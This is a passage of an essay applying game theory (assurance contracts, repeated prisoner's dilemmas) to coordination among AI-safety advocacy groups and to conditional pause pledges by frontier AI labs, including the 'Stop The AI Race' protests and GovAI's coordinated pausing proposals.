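*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proposes two mechanisms for starting a switch to more secure ways of routing data between the Internet's roughly 50,000 separately run networks. Engineers have already designed such methods, but a network that adopts one alone pays for new equipment and gets no extra security.

In the first, an insurer offers each network a policy that pays slightly more than the price of adoption if the others don't follow. No network then has to fear adopting alone, so all of them can adopt, and possibly none needs to buy the insurance. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a funder cover the losses of groups that speak plainly when others don't.

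In the second mechanism, each network can vote for adoption, and the system announces only whether all of them did. If they did, each must adopt or pay a penalty at least as large as the investment it avoided. Otherwise nobody is committed, and nobody learns who voted for it. Avramopoulos compares this to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which collects donors' money only if a project reaches its target. He accepts that requiring thousands of players to vote unanimously is unrealistic, since one software error could make the vote fail, and suggests a large enough majority would do.

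The secrecy would suit advocacy groups. A group that voted to talk about extinction could keep that from a nervous donor if the vote failed. But both mechanisms rely on three assumptions:

- Someone can enforce commitments.
- A third party can measure what each player spends on cooperating.
- A third party can check afterwards who cooperated.

Kickstarter can meet all three conditions because it deals in money. Advocacy groups could meet the third for a published text, but would struggle to meet it for a private conversation with an official. The second is even harder to meet, because an official who stops inviting a group seldom explains why. An insurer couldn't tell whether the group lost access because it spoke bluntly or because the official found it uninteresting. One charity is also unlikely to sue another for making a vague statement.

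### "If every other lab does the same"

Protesters have tried to get a conditional pledge from developers. Stop The AI Race (2026) asks the head of every major company to promise publicly to halt frontier development if "every other lab in the world credibly does the same". Independent auditors would check that every lab had stopped. The organisers first proposed this to Hassabis in September 2025. By their account, he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to it, but that international coordination was a key bottleneck. Amodei reportedly said at Davos that he would work something out if only he and Hassabis were involved.

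In March the protesters marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had by then revised its safety policy to remove a commitment to pause, as the organiser, Trazzi, noted in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026). A second march followed in July, and the demand now explicitly included China. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), Robin Sloan says he joined because of the demand's "elegance" and would not have joined a march against AI in general. According to Transformer, such a hedged demand can attract only a limited number of people.

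The phrase "does the same" is ambiguous. If it means that every other lab has stopped, all the labs can make the pledge and keep building without breaking it, since each is waiting for the rest. If it means that every other lab has made the same commitment, the pause begins when the last lab signs. Only the second reading makes the pledge a true assurance contract, which would also need a date, a definition of frontier development and rules for ending the pause.

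*Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI, describes four more detailed schemes, all triggered by tests for dangerous abilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with each other in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire one auditor, and all pause if any developer's model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if a model fails.

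The protesters' demand falls somewhere between the first three. Competition law hinders any private agreement of this kind, because rivals who jointly hold back a product may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good.

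Anthropic moved towards the idea in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that Anthropic thought a company that paused alone would mostly hand its lead to whoever carried on. A useful pause would need several well-resourced developers, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and oversight.

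On December 6, Amodei said that American companies should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying, and estimated that a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two. He considered a slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would restrict China's access to technology and China would limit its own AI for fear that the Communist Party could lose control.

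Aumann's argument applies fully here. Any developer gains if its rivals stop, whether or not it means to stop itself, so it has a reason to make the pledge either way. The pledge also commits it to less as the condition becomes less likely to be met. A chief executive who thinks China will never agree can promise to pause if China does, without changing any plans. The pledge would still have some value, because once a developer and its American rivals had all made it, the developer could no longer cite them as a reason to continue.

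A smaller agreement might test developers' intentions better. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China. Within that limit, American developers could slow down without China's help, so only a handful of companies would need to sign. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would expose their call as a bid to capture regulators. Anthropic has since partly met this challenge with slowdown steps of its own. For example, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AsiaOne. But a company could leave a voluntary agreement, just as it can delete a pause commitment from its own policy, and would be most likely to leave just after a rival announces a breakthrough.

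### Funders and the next meeting

Groups that meet repeatedly can enforce some promises themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma where two groups visit the same official, each gets 4 if both speak plainly, but a group that softens its message while the other speaks plainly gets 4.5. If the other group responds by staying mild from then on, the group that softened gets 3 instead of 4 at every later meeting. Softening is then worthwhile only if the chance of another meeting is below one third, assuming the other group always finds out. If the meetings are private and the other group finds out only a quarter of the time, the chance of another meeting has to be above two thirds for both groups to keep speaking plainly.

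The punishment also hurts the cause, because it means telling an official less. A funder can reward or penalise one group without silencing another. In the same game, a group gains half a point by softening its message, whatever the other group does, so a grant worth slightly more than half a point to each group that speaks plainly would make plain speech the better choice. The funder could ask applicants to publish what their staff believe about the risk, with probabilities and reasons, and renew grants partly on that basis. It would have to treat low estimates as generously as high ones, or groups would inflate their estimates to win grants.

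Relying on one funder instead of many makes joint action easier, but it also makes total silence far more likely. Suppose each funder has a 60 per cent chance of tolerating blunt talk. If ten groups have ten separate funders, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least eight groups are free to speak, and at least one almost certainly is. If a single funder supports all ten, there is a 60 per cent chance that they can all speak and a 40 per cent chance that none can.

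The groups may also misjudge what a major funder wants. If they believe it dislikes talk of extinction, they will avoid the subject even if the funder doesn't mind, and the funder may conclude from their reports that they aren't worried. The funder could correct this by writing to all its grantees at the same time to say that blunt public statements won't count against them. The grantees would still have to believe this, and the next round of grants would influence them more than the letter.

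There is little public evidence about what funders reward. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 superintelligence statement, is the largest single funder of PauseAI, according to Fortune (2026), so at least one major funder supports very direct campaigning. But PauseAI would probably have been direct without this funding, so its case is weak evidence of whether money makes cautious groups more or less frank.

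### Trying to bring the advocates together

Sherman told Transformer that the field consists of "islands" that need an ocean to connect them. CeSIA has called the movement highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea, and said that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. It therefore suggested that making people aware of the risks might be more urgent than promoting any one policy.

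An American advocate who had worked on building coordination among US groups replied that the work had been somewhat helpful but had limits. The groups have different funders, principles and interests, and telling one another about their projects doesn't lead them to choose one and all switch to it. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since exchanging plans reduces some doubt about what others are doing but gives no group a reason to change its own plans. An assurance contract would provide a reason, at least for groups whose main worry is acting alone.

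The protests are a modest success by comparison. Thirteen groups took part in the July march, according to Trazzi, who expected about 200 people. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half of the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as those opposing data centres. The groups could march together because the demand was a single sentence addressed to somebody else, and none of them had to change what it told its own members or officials. A joint commitment to risk clarity would require that change, and a group whose principles or funders rule it out won't sign, no matter how many others do.
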